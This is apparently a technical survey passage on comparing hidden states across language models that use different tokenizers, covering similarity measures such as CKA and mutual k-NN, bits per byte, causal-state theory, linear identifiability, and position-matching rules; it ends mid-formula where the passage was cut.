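# Comparing hidden representations across models with different tokenizers

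## Tokens, hidden states and why the comparison is hard

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or single byte that the model reads or writes as one unit. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, and the set of all tokens it can produce is its vocabulary. Developers use different tokenizers, so two models often receive different sequences of tokens for the same sentence. Each model then turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers compare these vectors to find out whether two models represent language in the same way.

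In their influential paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that separately trained networks, even those for images and those for text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Testing this idea on two language models is difficult because each vector belongs to a token, and the two models may split the same text into different tokens. The same problem arises when connecting two models or training one on the outputs of another.

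### Building a tokenizer

The best-known method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It splits each training word into characters, adds an end-of-word mark, and counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs. It then merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again, until it reaches the number of merges the developer has set. The size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

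In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the final "r". The tokenizer splits new text by applying these merges in the same order, so "lower", which was not a training word, becomes [low][er].

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the unigram tokenizer, which starts with an oversized vocabulary and repeatedly removes the pieces whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text. It then splits any given text in the most probable way. A byte-level tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary of the 256 possible byte values and a few special symbols, so it learns nothing from training text.

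A subword vocabulary allows many splits of the same text. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", including [Hell][o][ world] and [H][ello][ world], and a model handles each as a completely different input. The tokenizer normally produces just one of them, called the canonical tokenization.

Smaller design choices also affect how text is split. Most tokenizers first break text at spaces, so "New York" can never become one token (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*). GPT-2's tokenizer always cuts "we'll" in two, but BLOOM's does not have to. Some tokenizers group digits in threes, while others separate every digit. The fourteen tokenizers in *TokSuite* have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

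### From token to prediction

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for what happens next in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. Each token in the vocabulary has a numeric ID. The model stores a matrix with one column per token and uses the ID to look up the token's column. This column is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. At this stage, [un] has the same vector wherever it occurs. In the designs the paper describes, the model then usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sequence.

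The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using attention, which mixes in information from other positions, and a small network that processes each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. In GPT-style models, a mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the hidden state at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*.

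After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix $W_u$ with one row per token. It turns the hidden state $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u h)$$

Training adjusts the whole chain so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability.

### One phrase, two tokenizers

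Two imaginary tokenizers, A and B, split the phrase "unbelievable results" (20 characters, including the space) differently. A produces [un][believable][ results], while B produces [un][bel][iev][able][ results].

| Position | Token in A | Characters read | Token in B | Characters read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [un] | 2 | [un] | 2 |
| 2 | [believable] | 12 | [bel] | 5 |
| 3 | [ results] | 20 | [iev] | 8 |
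| 4 | none | – | [able] | 12 |
| 5 | none | – | [ results] | 20 |

Suppose a researcher pairs the second hidden state of one model with the second of the other. Model A's state follows "unbelievable" and model B's follows "unbel". By position 3, model A has processed the whole phrase, while model B is still partway through the first word. The researcher could learn little about the two models from a low similarity score here, because the paired states follow different stretches of text.

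This example contains three separate mismatches. The first is in position. A yields three tokens and B yields five, so the same token index refers to different places in the text. A researcher can fix much of this by pairing the hidden states at characters 2, 12 and 20, where both tokenizers end a token. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing Llama-3.1 and Qwen3.5 models. The same byte of a long text has a different token index under each, so the paper measures length in bytes and anchors its measurements where both tokenizers begin a token. Other pairing rules exist, and the choice among them affects the result.

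The vocabularies also differ. Model A may have no input embedding for [bel], and the two output heads produce lists of probabilities that differ in length and whose entries stand for different strings. Even when both models predict "believable" after "un", model A puts its probability on [believable] and model B on [bel].

The hardest mismatch is in the text each hidden state is computed from. Model B has a state after "unbel" and another after "unbeliev". Model A has neither, because none of its tokens end at those points, and no pairing rule can supply them. At character 12 both models have processed the same text, but model A received "believable" as one stored vector while model B had to combine three. Altıntaş and colleagues make the same point with "dogs". A model that receives [dog][s] can reuse what it learned about "dog", but it has to combine two tokens, which a model with a single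 token for "dogs" does not have to do.

### Comparing vectors without comparing coordinates

Even when two models share a tokenizer, their hidden states cannot be compared number by number. The states may differ in width, the count of numbers in each vector. Wolfram and Schein (2025) observe in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* that even at equal width, one network's activations could match another's except that the axes are reordered or the signs flipped.

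Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show why the coordinates of hidden states are arbitrary. Let $X$ be the hidden states and $W$ the weights of the layer that takes them as input. Multiplying the states by any invertible matrix $M$ and the weights by its inverse can change the coordinates, but the network still computes the same output because $(XM)(M^{-1}W) = XW$.

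Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should be unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by every invertible matrix. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, is sensitive to how far the data stretch in each direction, and the directions of greatest stretch tend to be similar across separately trained networks. Also, once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, a score that is unaffected by all invertible maps generally cannot distinguish one representation from another. To get the score they want, they compare the relations among inputs within one model with the relations among the same inputs within the other.

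Their score is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Feed the same *n* inputs to both models, stack the resulting vectors as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*, of $(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$. It is large when the pairs with a high inner product in one model also have a high inner product in the other. The denominator brings the score between 0 and 1. CKA ignores shifts, rotations and overall scale. Because it sums over all pairs, it reflects the broad arrangement of the inputs, and small local changes hardly move it.

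Mutual k-NN, the measure that Huh and colleagues used, looks only at the neighbourhood. For each input *i*, let $N_X(i)$ be the *k* other inputs closest to it in the first model and $N_Y(i)$ the *k* closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mutual\ k\text{-}NN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The mutual nearest-neighbour metric ignores exact distances, the order of the neighbours, and everything outside the neighbour list. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They defend the switch by asking whether it matters that two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

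A small constructed case shows the arithmetic. Six inputs, *a* to *f*, have hidden states that are single numbers, and *k* is 2.

| Input | State in model 1 | State in model 2 | Neighbours in model 1 | Neighbours in model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | b, c | b, c | 2 of 2 |
| b | 2 | 20 | a, c | a, c | 2 of 2 |
| c | 6 | 100 | a, b | d, e | 0 of 2 |
| d | 14 | 140 | e, f | c, e | 1 of 2 |
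| e | 17 | 170 | d, f | d, f | 2 of 2 |
| f | 21 | 210 | d, e | d, e | 2 of 2 |

The shares are 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Model 2's numbers are ten times as large, but that makes no difference. The only real change is that *c* has moved from near *a* and *b* towards *d* and *e*. Linear CKA, which for single numbers is the squared correlation, is still about 0.96 on the same data because the overall layout has barely changed.

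Whether 0.75 is high depends on what unrelated representations would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that they score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.4 here. The score also climbs to 1 as *k* approaches the number of inputs, however different the representations are, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes. Real studies use many more inputs. Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 web texts and *k* = 10, which gives a chance level of about 0.005. They compared hidden states at the last token of each text, where both models have read all of it. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on 7 of the 10 neighbours, so that text contributes a score of 0.7 to the average. CKA also has a chance level, which rises with the width of the vectors, and researchers disagree about how far to trust either score.

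### Bits per byte

Comparisons of hidden states often come with a measure of how well each model predicts text, and here again the tokens get in the way. The usual training loss is an average per token. Suppose models A and B both give "unbelievable results" a probability of 2 to the power −30, a total cost of 30 bits. Per token that is 10 bits for model A and 6 for model B, though they have predicted the phrase equally well. Bits per byte divides by the length of the text instead:

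$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\text{average bits per token}$$

The phrase is 20 bytes long, and both models score 1.5. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the standard justification for comparing these scores across tokenizers, which is that the byte count depends only on the raw text.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this is only partly right. If models A and B are both untrained, have vocabularies of 32,768 tokens, and give every token the same probability, each token takes 15 bits. The phrase then takes 45 bits with model A and 75 with model B, or 2.25 and 3.75 bits per byte, even though neither model has learned anything. On English web text with BPE tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

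Bits per byte is also an unreliable guide to the ability of trained models. In one set of models that shared a 24-layer design and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers, it correlated only weakly with results on four benchmarks, from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics. It is a fair measure of how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but it is weaker evidence that one model is better than another. Huh and colleagues plotted the agreement between language and vision models against a score based on bits per byte, so some of the spread in that score may come from the tokenizers.

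### The text or the cuts

Two released models may show high similarity because they learned the same structure from similar text, or because their tokenizers split text into much the same pieces. In the second case, part of the agreement was there before training began. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the tokenizers of well-known open models, whose vocabularies range from about 30,000 entries for BERT to 256,000 for Gemma. Most families overlapped substantially, often by more than 60%, and only BERT had a low overlap, at under 16%. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model may therefore be a weak test of how a different tokenizer affects representations. The comparison is also confounded because, as Altıntaş and colleagues warn, those models differ in training data, training length and architecture as well.

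The structure of text may make some ways of dividing it into tokens more natural than others. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers directly on bytes, so a typical token of about four bytes becomes four positions. When their one-billion-parameter model copied strings of English words without the spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words. They then made 7 of the 28 layers work on averages over short spans of bytes, and performance stayed close to normal without retraining. The model had apparently learned to group bytes into something like tokens. These results are evidence about where information collects, but not about whether the resulting vectors resemble those of a model with an ordinary tokenizer.

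Researchers have tried several ways to separate the effect of the text from the effect of how it is split into tokens. Theorists ask what a perfect predictor would have to represent under different choices of tokens. Some experimenters feed one model the same text split in several ways, and others compare released models layer by layer. More demanding tests make models work together. Stitching runs the first layers of one model and finishes the computation in another, vocabulary replacement gives a trained model new tokens, and distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher that uses a different tokenizer. The most direct experiments train models that differ only in their tokenizers.

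## Theory: how the choice of tokens changes what a perfect predictor must represent

A perfect predictor gives every possible continuation of a text its true probability. No real model does this, but the ideal case lets theorists work out which differences in the preceding context a model must represent because of the text itself, and which it must represent only because of its tokenizer.

### Causal states

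If two pasts give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, a predictor can treat them as one, because nothing it will ever see depends on which of them occurred. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the resulting classes of pasts causal states. For a sequence of symbols, two pasts $s$ and $s'$ belong to the same causal state when

$$P(\text{future}\mid s)=P(\text{future}\mid s')\quad\text{for every possible future of every length}$$

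One can reach these classes by grouping all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting each group by the probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on indefinitely.

A predictor that merges two causal states makes worse predictions. Suppose 0 always follows one past, 1 always follows another, and the two pasts are equally common. With separate states, the predictor is always right. With a merged state, it has to give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, so its log loss is one bit per prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove the general case from the fact that a mixture of different distributions has higher entropy (average uncertainty, in bits) than the distributions have on average. An optimal predictor can split causal states further, but it can merge them only for pasts with zero probability.

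They also prove that no other optimal set of states is smaller, with size measured by the entropy of the current state, or "statistical complexity", and that any optimal set of the same size is a relabelling. Two perfect models of the same symbol sequence must therefore make the same minimum set of distinctions, whatever else each tracks. The theorems do not determine how a model arranges its vectors. They also allow infinitely many states, which *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes as typical for sources whose current internal state and latest symbol do not determine the next internal state.

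### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such states in small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which are random sources that move between a few internal states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and can at best work out how probable each source state is. These probabilities make up the belief state. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the current probabilities, and let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ hold the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from each source state to each other one. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief state is

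$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, so the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their sources emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and starts again. An observer who joins at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both pasts therefore give the same prediction for the next token, but not for the one after it, which is certainly 0 after "01" and is 1 with probability 3/4 after "10". A predictor that merged the two pasts would predict the next token just as well but the following one worse.

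In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three internal states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief state consists of three probabilities, so it is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal. They trained a transformer on Mess3 data and used linear regression to find an affine map from its 64-dimensional hidden states to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in the hidden states of the final layer. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the flexibility of the fit alone.

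A second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next token. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded on the hidden states of all layers joined into one vector. Distances between belief states then explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them ($R^2=0.95$), while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. The transformer's hidden states therefore contained information about later tokens that was not needed to predict the next one.

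A transformer does not obviously have to represent belief states at each position, or to represent them linearly. A recurrent network passes everything it has retained through one state, so to predict optimally it must keep the causal states distinct there. A transformer can look back at earlier positions through attention. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that an optimal transformer must hold all the information needed to distinguish these states somewhere across the layers at each position. The representation does not have to be linear, since another researcher built by hand a transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear arrangement of belief states. Ordinary training did produce a linear arrangement, but this is an empirical finding from sources with three to five internal states and vocabularies of two or three tokens.

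In a long sequence, the belief states that keep recurring correspond to the source's causal states. The transformers in these experiments read the source's symbols directly, but putting a tokenizer between the source and the model can change those states.

### One text, two alphabets

Shalizi and Crutchfield's first definition fixes the set of symbols, and everything after it depends on that choice. Two small constructed cases show that changing the tokens can add or remove causal states.

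In a text of fair coin flips, written as "a" and "b", the past doesn't help predict the next character, so there is a single causal state over characters. Suppose a greedy tokenizer, which always takes the longest token that fits, splits this text with the vocabulary {a, b, ab}. If it produces [a], the next character cannot be "b", because the tokenizer would then have produced [ab]. The next token must therefore begin with "a", and the character after that "a" determines whether the token is [a] or [ab]. After [b] or [ab], the next character can be either "a" or "b".

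| Last token | Next is [a] | Next is [ab] | Next is [b] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [a] | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| [b] or [ab] | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A perfect token model needs two causal states for text with no structure. It is in the first state a third of the time, so its statistical complexity is about 0.92 bits, compared with zero for a perfect character model, which needs only one state. The three tokens are equally common overall, so a token model with only one state would give each a probability of 1/3 and have a loss of about 1.58 bits per token. With two states, the loss is 1.33 bits. Since the average token covers 4/3 characters, this equals one bit per character. The perfect character model has the same loss, so the two perfect models have equal bits per byte despite their different numbers of states.

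In other texts, a tokenizer reduces the number of states a perfect predictor must distinguish. Suppose that a text consists of independent blocks, each either "ab" or "cc" with equal probability. A character model has to distinguish three recurrent causal states: a block has just ended, "a" has just begun a block, or "c" has just begun a block. In the first state, the next character is "a" or "c" with equal probability, and in the other two it is certain. If the reader joins at an unknown point, there are additional causal states while it has seen only "c", but the first "a" or "b" reveals its position in the block. With the tokens {ab, cc}, each token is independent of the previous ones and equally likely to be either, so one causal state is enough.

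In the block text, tokenization reduces what the model must track. The character model must represent that it is in the middle of a block, while the token model has no hidden state there. At the end of a block, both models predict "ab" or "cc" with equal probability. In the coin-flip text, the tokenizer splits "ba" as [b][a] if another "a" follows, and after those two characters the two perfect models give different predictions for what comes next, even though they have received the same text.

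### What a canonical tokenization adds to the text

The disagreement comes from the way the tokenizer chooses the last token. At a given position, a character model conditions only on the text so far, $x$. A token model also conditions on the tokenizer having ended a token there instead of extending it. The tokenizer may have had to look at later characters to do so, in which case the token history can contain information about those characters that the character history lacks. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) makes this point about greedy tokenizers, whose token boundaries can depend on symbols that the model has yet to predict.

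To convert character predictions into token predictions, start from a rule that Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, state in general form. The true probability of a token sequence is the total probability of all texts that the tokenizer turns into it. Let $t_{1:m}$ be the tokens so far and $x$ the text they spell. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that a text begins with $x$, and $r(t_{1:m})$ for the probability that a text with this beginning has a canonical tokenization that starts with $t_{1:m}$. The probability of seeing these tokens is then $p(x)\,r(t_{1:m})$. Adding a token $v$ gives $p(x)\,p(v\mid x)\,r(t_{1:m},v)$, where $p(v\mid x)$ is the character-level probability that the characters of $v$ come next. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the prediction of a perfect token model:

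$$q(v\mid t_{1:m})=p(v\mid x)\;\frac{r(t_{1:m},v)}{r(t_{1:m})}$$

We can check the formula on the coin flips. After [a], $r(t_{1:m})$ is 1/2, because half of all texts continue with "b" and would have produced [ab] instead. The characters "ab" come next with probability 1/4, and when they do, the tokenizer always produces [ab]. The formula therefore gives 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2, which matches the table. For [b] the numerator is zero, because the tokenizer never puts [b] straight after [a].

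The two models also use the same number of bits in total. When [a] follows [b], the token model uses two bits for a single character, twice as many as the character model. The extra bit encodes the fact that the next character is another "a", which the character model encodes one step later.

At a given position, the two models have the same probabilities for the future text exactly when $r(t_{1:m})=1$, that is, when the text already read determines the tokenization up to that point. This always holds for a byte-level tokenizer. It also holds for a greedy tokenizer if no token is the beginning of another, as with {ab, cc}, because each token is complete once its last character is read. Ordinary subword vocabularies violate this no-prefix condition throughout, since they contain single characters as well as longer tokens that start with them.

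For two subword models, both tokenizers must rule out the same continuations. Suppose tokenizer A has both [ dog] and [ dogs] in its vocabulary, while B has only [ dog]. When A produces [ dog], the token is strong evidence that the next letter is not "s". The evidence is not conclusive, because a BPE tokenizer does not always take the longest match and might split " dogsled" after the "g". B's [ dog] provides no such evidence, so B's model must assign substantial probability to the plural. If we pair the two hidden states at the end of " dog", both models have processed the same text, but their predictions for the next letter should still differ.

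GPT-2 shows how strong the effect can be in a real model. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave it the beginning of the proverb about the one-eyed man, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 predicted [ one] as the next token with a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, which became a separate token, the probability of [one] fell to 0.0000005. GPT-2's vocabulary contains [ one] with the space included, so in training text a separate space token is almost never followed by "one", and the added space was evidence against the right word.

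Vieira and colleagues also give the conversion in the other direction. The probability that a text begins with $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that cover it, meaning that they first reach or pass the end of $x$ with their last token:

$$p(x)=\sum_{t_{1:m}\ \text{covers}\ x} q(t_{1:m})$$

For the prompt "Hello, worl", GPT-2's tokenizer produces a sequence ending in the token [l], and the most likely next token then gives the misspelling "worlwide". The full sum over token sequences has 36,608 terms, but [Hello][,][ world] alone accounts for 98% of the probability, so "d" is by far the most likely next letter. The number of terms can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable sequences at each step. In four open models, the error levelled off once they kept about eight.

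This sum puts models with different vocabularies on a common scale. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine the predictions of several such models over bytes, and some distillation methods score text in a similar way. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that a token model that converges to the true token distribution also converges to the true distribution of texts when encoding and then decoding the texts leaves their probabilities unchanged. A tokenizer that converts everything to lower case would violate this condition. If two tokenizers meet it, perfect models built on them assign the same probability to every complete text. Their predictions may still differ at a particular point within a text, and a hidden state belongs to such a point.

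### Limited context

So far we have assumed that the perfect predictor has unlimited context. When the context window is limited, the choice of tokens can affect how well a model predicts, as well as what it has to represent.

Suppose a character model of the block text is given only the last two characters, and they are "cc". Either a "cc" block has just ended, or one has ended and another is half finished. The first case is twice as common, so the best estimate of the probability that the next character is "c" is 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. A model with the tokens {ab, cc} needs no context to predict the next token as well as possible.

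Fesharaki and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take a source in which the next symbol depends on the previous $k$ symbols and replace each symbol with a block of $M$ smaller ones, much as a byte-level model replaces a word with its bytes. They give a model of the original symbols a window of length $w$ and a model of the small symbols a window of length $Mw$, which nominally covers the same stretch. The best possible loss with small symbols is never lower than with the original ones, and the gap is the sum of two terms. The first is the extra loss from not knowing where in a block the next symbol falls. The second is the extra loss from history that drops out because the window does not line up with the blocks. The second term disappears once $w$ is greater than $k$, but the first can remain. They suggest the first term as a possible reason why byte- and character-level models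 have trailed models with subword tokens, though the theorem covers only fixed windows over idealised sources.

Longer tokens can have the opposite effect. On a binary source whose next symbol depends on the previous 12, a transformer that read single symbols needed a window of 12 to reach the lowest possible loss. When Fesharaki and colleagues gave the same architecture a greedy tokenizer and a window of only four tokens, its loss moved towards that minimum as the vocabulary grew. So two models with the same window length in tokens may be unable to represent the same past, because one tokenizer fits more text into each token.

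### When the last layer is unique up to a linear map

Causal states show which pasts a model must keep apart, but not where the corresponding vectors lie. For the last layer, a separate line of theory gives an answer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider every model that computes its probabilities with a softmax. Written out for a single token $y$, this is

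$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

In a language model, $x$ is the sequence of tokens so far, $f(x)$ is the final hidden state, and $g(y)$ is the row of the output head for token $y$. This description applies to GPT-2 and most later transformers, however they compute $f$.

Suppose that two such models have hidden states of the same width $M$ and give every next token the same probability after every input. Suppose also that they meet the theorem's diversity condition, which requires $M$ pairs of tokens whose differences in output-head vectors are linearly independent in both models, and therefore at least $M+1$ tokens. Then the same invertible matrix relates the two models' final hidden states for all inputs.

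The proof compares two tokens, $y_A$ and $y_B$. Because the models agree on both probabilities, they agree on the ratio between them. Taking the logarithm of this ratio removes the sum in the denominator and leaves, with a prime for the second model,

$$\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)\cdot f'(x)$$

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the $M$ differences are the columns of the matrices $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so $f'(x)=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}f(x)$, and the matrix multiplying $f(x)$ does not depend on $x$.

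*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirements of diversity and equal width. A hidden state may contain components that have no effect on the output head's probabilities, and two models with identical predictions can differ arbitrarily in these components. The paper proves that the remaining parts of the two models' hidden states are still related by an invertible linear map. Conversely, two models whose hidden states are related in this way make the same predictions.

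This also helps explain why similar linear patterns appear in so many models. For example, in the output head, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the components that affect predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of one pair's probabilities is proportional to that of the other pair across all contexts. This condition depends only on the predictions, so any other model with the same predictions must share the pattern.

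No two trained models have exactly the same predictions, and neither paper proves that nearly equal predictions lead to nearly linear relations between hidden states. Marconato and colleagues add that models of this form never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so they cannot match a text source in which some sequences never occur. There is some evidence that the result holds in practice. Roeder and colleagues fed about 2,000 sentences to the four released sizes of GPT-2. For each layer they examined, they kept the directions in which the hidden states varied most and measured how well linear combinations of these directions correlated between models. Correlations were clearly higher in the last layer than in three earlier ones, but all four models share a tokenizer, which is the most favourable condition for this test.

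### Where the proof needs a common vocabulary

The proof relies on a common vocabulary when it compares the ratio for $y_A$ and $y_B$ in both models. If the second model lacks these tokens, it has no probabilities to compare and no output-head vectors to put into $L'$.

The proof can't simply be restricted to the tokens that both vocabularies contain, because a shared token can mean different things in the two models. Suppose one vocabulary has [bel] but not [believable], and the other has both. After "un", the first model's probability for [bel] includes the probability of "unbelievable", while the second model's mostly does not.

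In the coin-flip example, a character model always gives "a" and "b" equal probability, so their ratio is 1. With the vocabulary {a, b, ab}, the ratio of [a]'s probability to [b]'s is 1/2 after [b], and it has no finite value after [a], because [b] is impossible. Both models predict perfectly, and the larger vocabulary contains both of the character model's tokens. But the character model can use the same final hidden state at every position, while the token model needs two different ones. An invertible map can't turn one vector into two, so the theorem's conclusion is false here, even for positions where both models have read the same text.

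Marconato and colleagues prove their theorem only for models with the same vocabulary. They hypothesise that it extends to the tokens shared by two different vocabularies "under suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities", but they do not prove this or specify the conditions, and no one else seems to have published a proof. The coin-flip example shows that the theorem does not extend without conditions.

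The conversion formula suggests what a sufficient condition would look like. In the ratio of two tokens $v$ and $w$, the factor $r(t_{1:m})$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{q(v\mid t_{1:m})}{q(w\mid t_{1:m})}=\frac{p(v\mid x)}{p(w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{r(t_{1:m},v)}{r(t_{1:m},w)}$$

The first fraction on the right depends only on the text, so it is the same for both tokenizers. If the second fraction is also the same for both, or differs only by a factor that does not depend on the context, each pair of tokens again gives a linear equation, possibly with an added constant. With enough such pairs to satisfy the diversity condition, the earlier argument still applies, and an affine map connects the final hidden states wherever both tokenizers end a token. This short calculation assumes perfect predictors and does not establish how closely real ones match the result.

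Real vocabularies probably satisfy the condition only in part. It is easiest to meet for tokens that neither tokenizer joins to the text before or after them, perhaps including some punctuation marks. It is harder to meet for tokens that begin words. If only one vocabulary can extend [ the] to [ thermo], the second fraction changes with how likely the next word is to start with "thermo". The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states with 768 dimensions, so the argument would need at least 769 suitable tokens, and wider models would need more. Two vocabularies may come close to meeting the condition if they overlap heavily and extend their shared tokens in similar ways. This is one more reason why the overlap between popular models' tokenizers makes high similarity in their last layers hard to interpret.

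These theorems guarantee nothing about earlier layers, even when the vocabularies are identical, because two models can make the same predictions and compute them in entirely different ways. If models with different tokenizers turn out to have similar middle layers, the explanation must be how networks learn, or structure in the text that does not depend on how it is split into tokens.

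## Matching positions between two token sequences

Theory does not settle whether the middle layers of real models agree, so researchers have to measure it. To do that, they must first decide which hidden states to pair. Most use a fixed rule that needs only the text and the two tokenizers, though some distillation methods learn a soft match during training.

The table shows how the common rules match positions in "unbelievable results", which tokenizer A splits into [un][believable][ results] and tokenizer B into [un][bel][iev][able][ results]. Each pair gives the number of characters model A has read, followed by the number model B has read. For example, 12–5 pairs A's state after "unbelievable" with B's state after "unbel".

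| Rule | Pairs (A–B) | States left out |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the text | 20–20 | A: 2, 12; B: 2, 5, 8, 12 |
| Mean over the text | average of 3 states – average of 5 | none |
| Last token of each word | 12–12, 20–20 | A: 2; B: 2, 5, 8 |
| Shared boundaries | 2–2, 12–12, 20–20 | B: 5, 8 |
| Ends at or after, from A to B | 2–2, 12–12, 20–20 | B: 5, 8 |
| Ends at or after, from B to A | 2–2, 12–5, 12–8, 12–12, 20–20 | none |
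| Edit distance (a simple version) | 2–2, 2–5, 2–8, 12–12, 20–20 | none |

### One vector per text

The simplest approach is to keep one vector per model for the whole text, such as the last-token state that Wolfram and Schein used. The other token boundaries then don't need to match, but a text of a thousand tokens yields only one pair of vectors, with no comparison at the positions inside it. The last state can also depend heavily on how the text ends, for example with a full stop or with an end-of-text token that only one tokenizer adds.

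In *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) extracted sentence representations differently for decoders and encoders. For decoders such as GPT, where each position can draw only on the text up to that point, they put each sentence into a prompt to give its meaning in one word, so every input ended in the same words. They then kept the last layer's state at the final position. For encoders, where every position can draw on the whole text, they averaged the layer 7 states across positions.

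An average uses every state, but the tokenizer determines how much each part of the text counts. The string "believable" supplies one of the three states in A's average and three of the five in B's.

Averages also depend on the number of tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, start from the fact that the hidden states of a transformer usually share a large common component $\mu$. They treat the rest of each state as random noise. Averaging $n$ states keeps $\mu$ and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the averages of long texts all lie close to $\mu$ and therefore close to one another. For two unrelated sequences of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) is about

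$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

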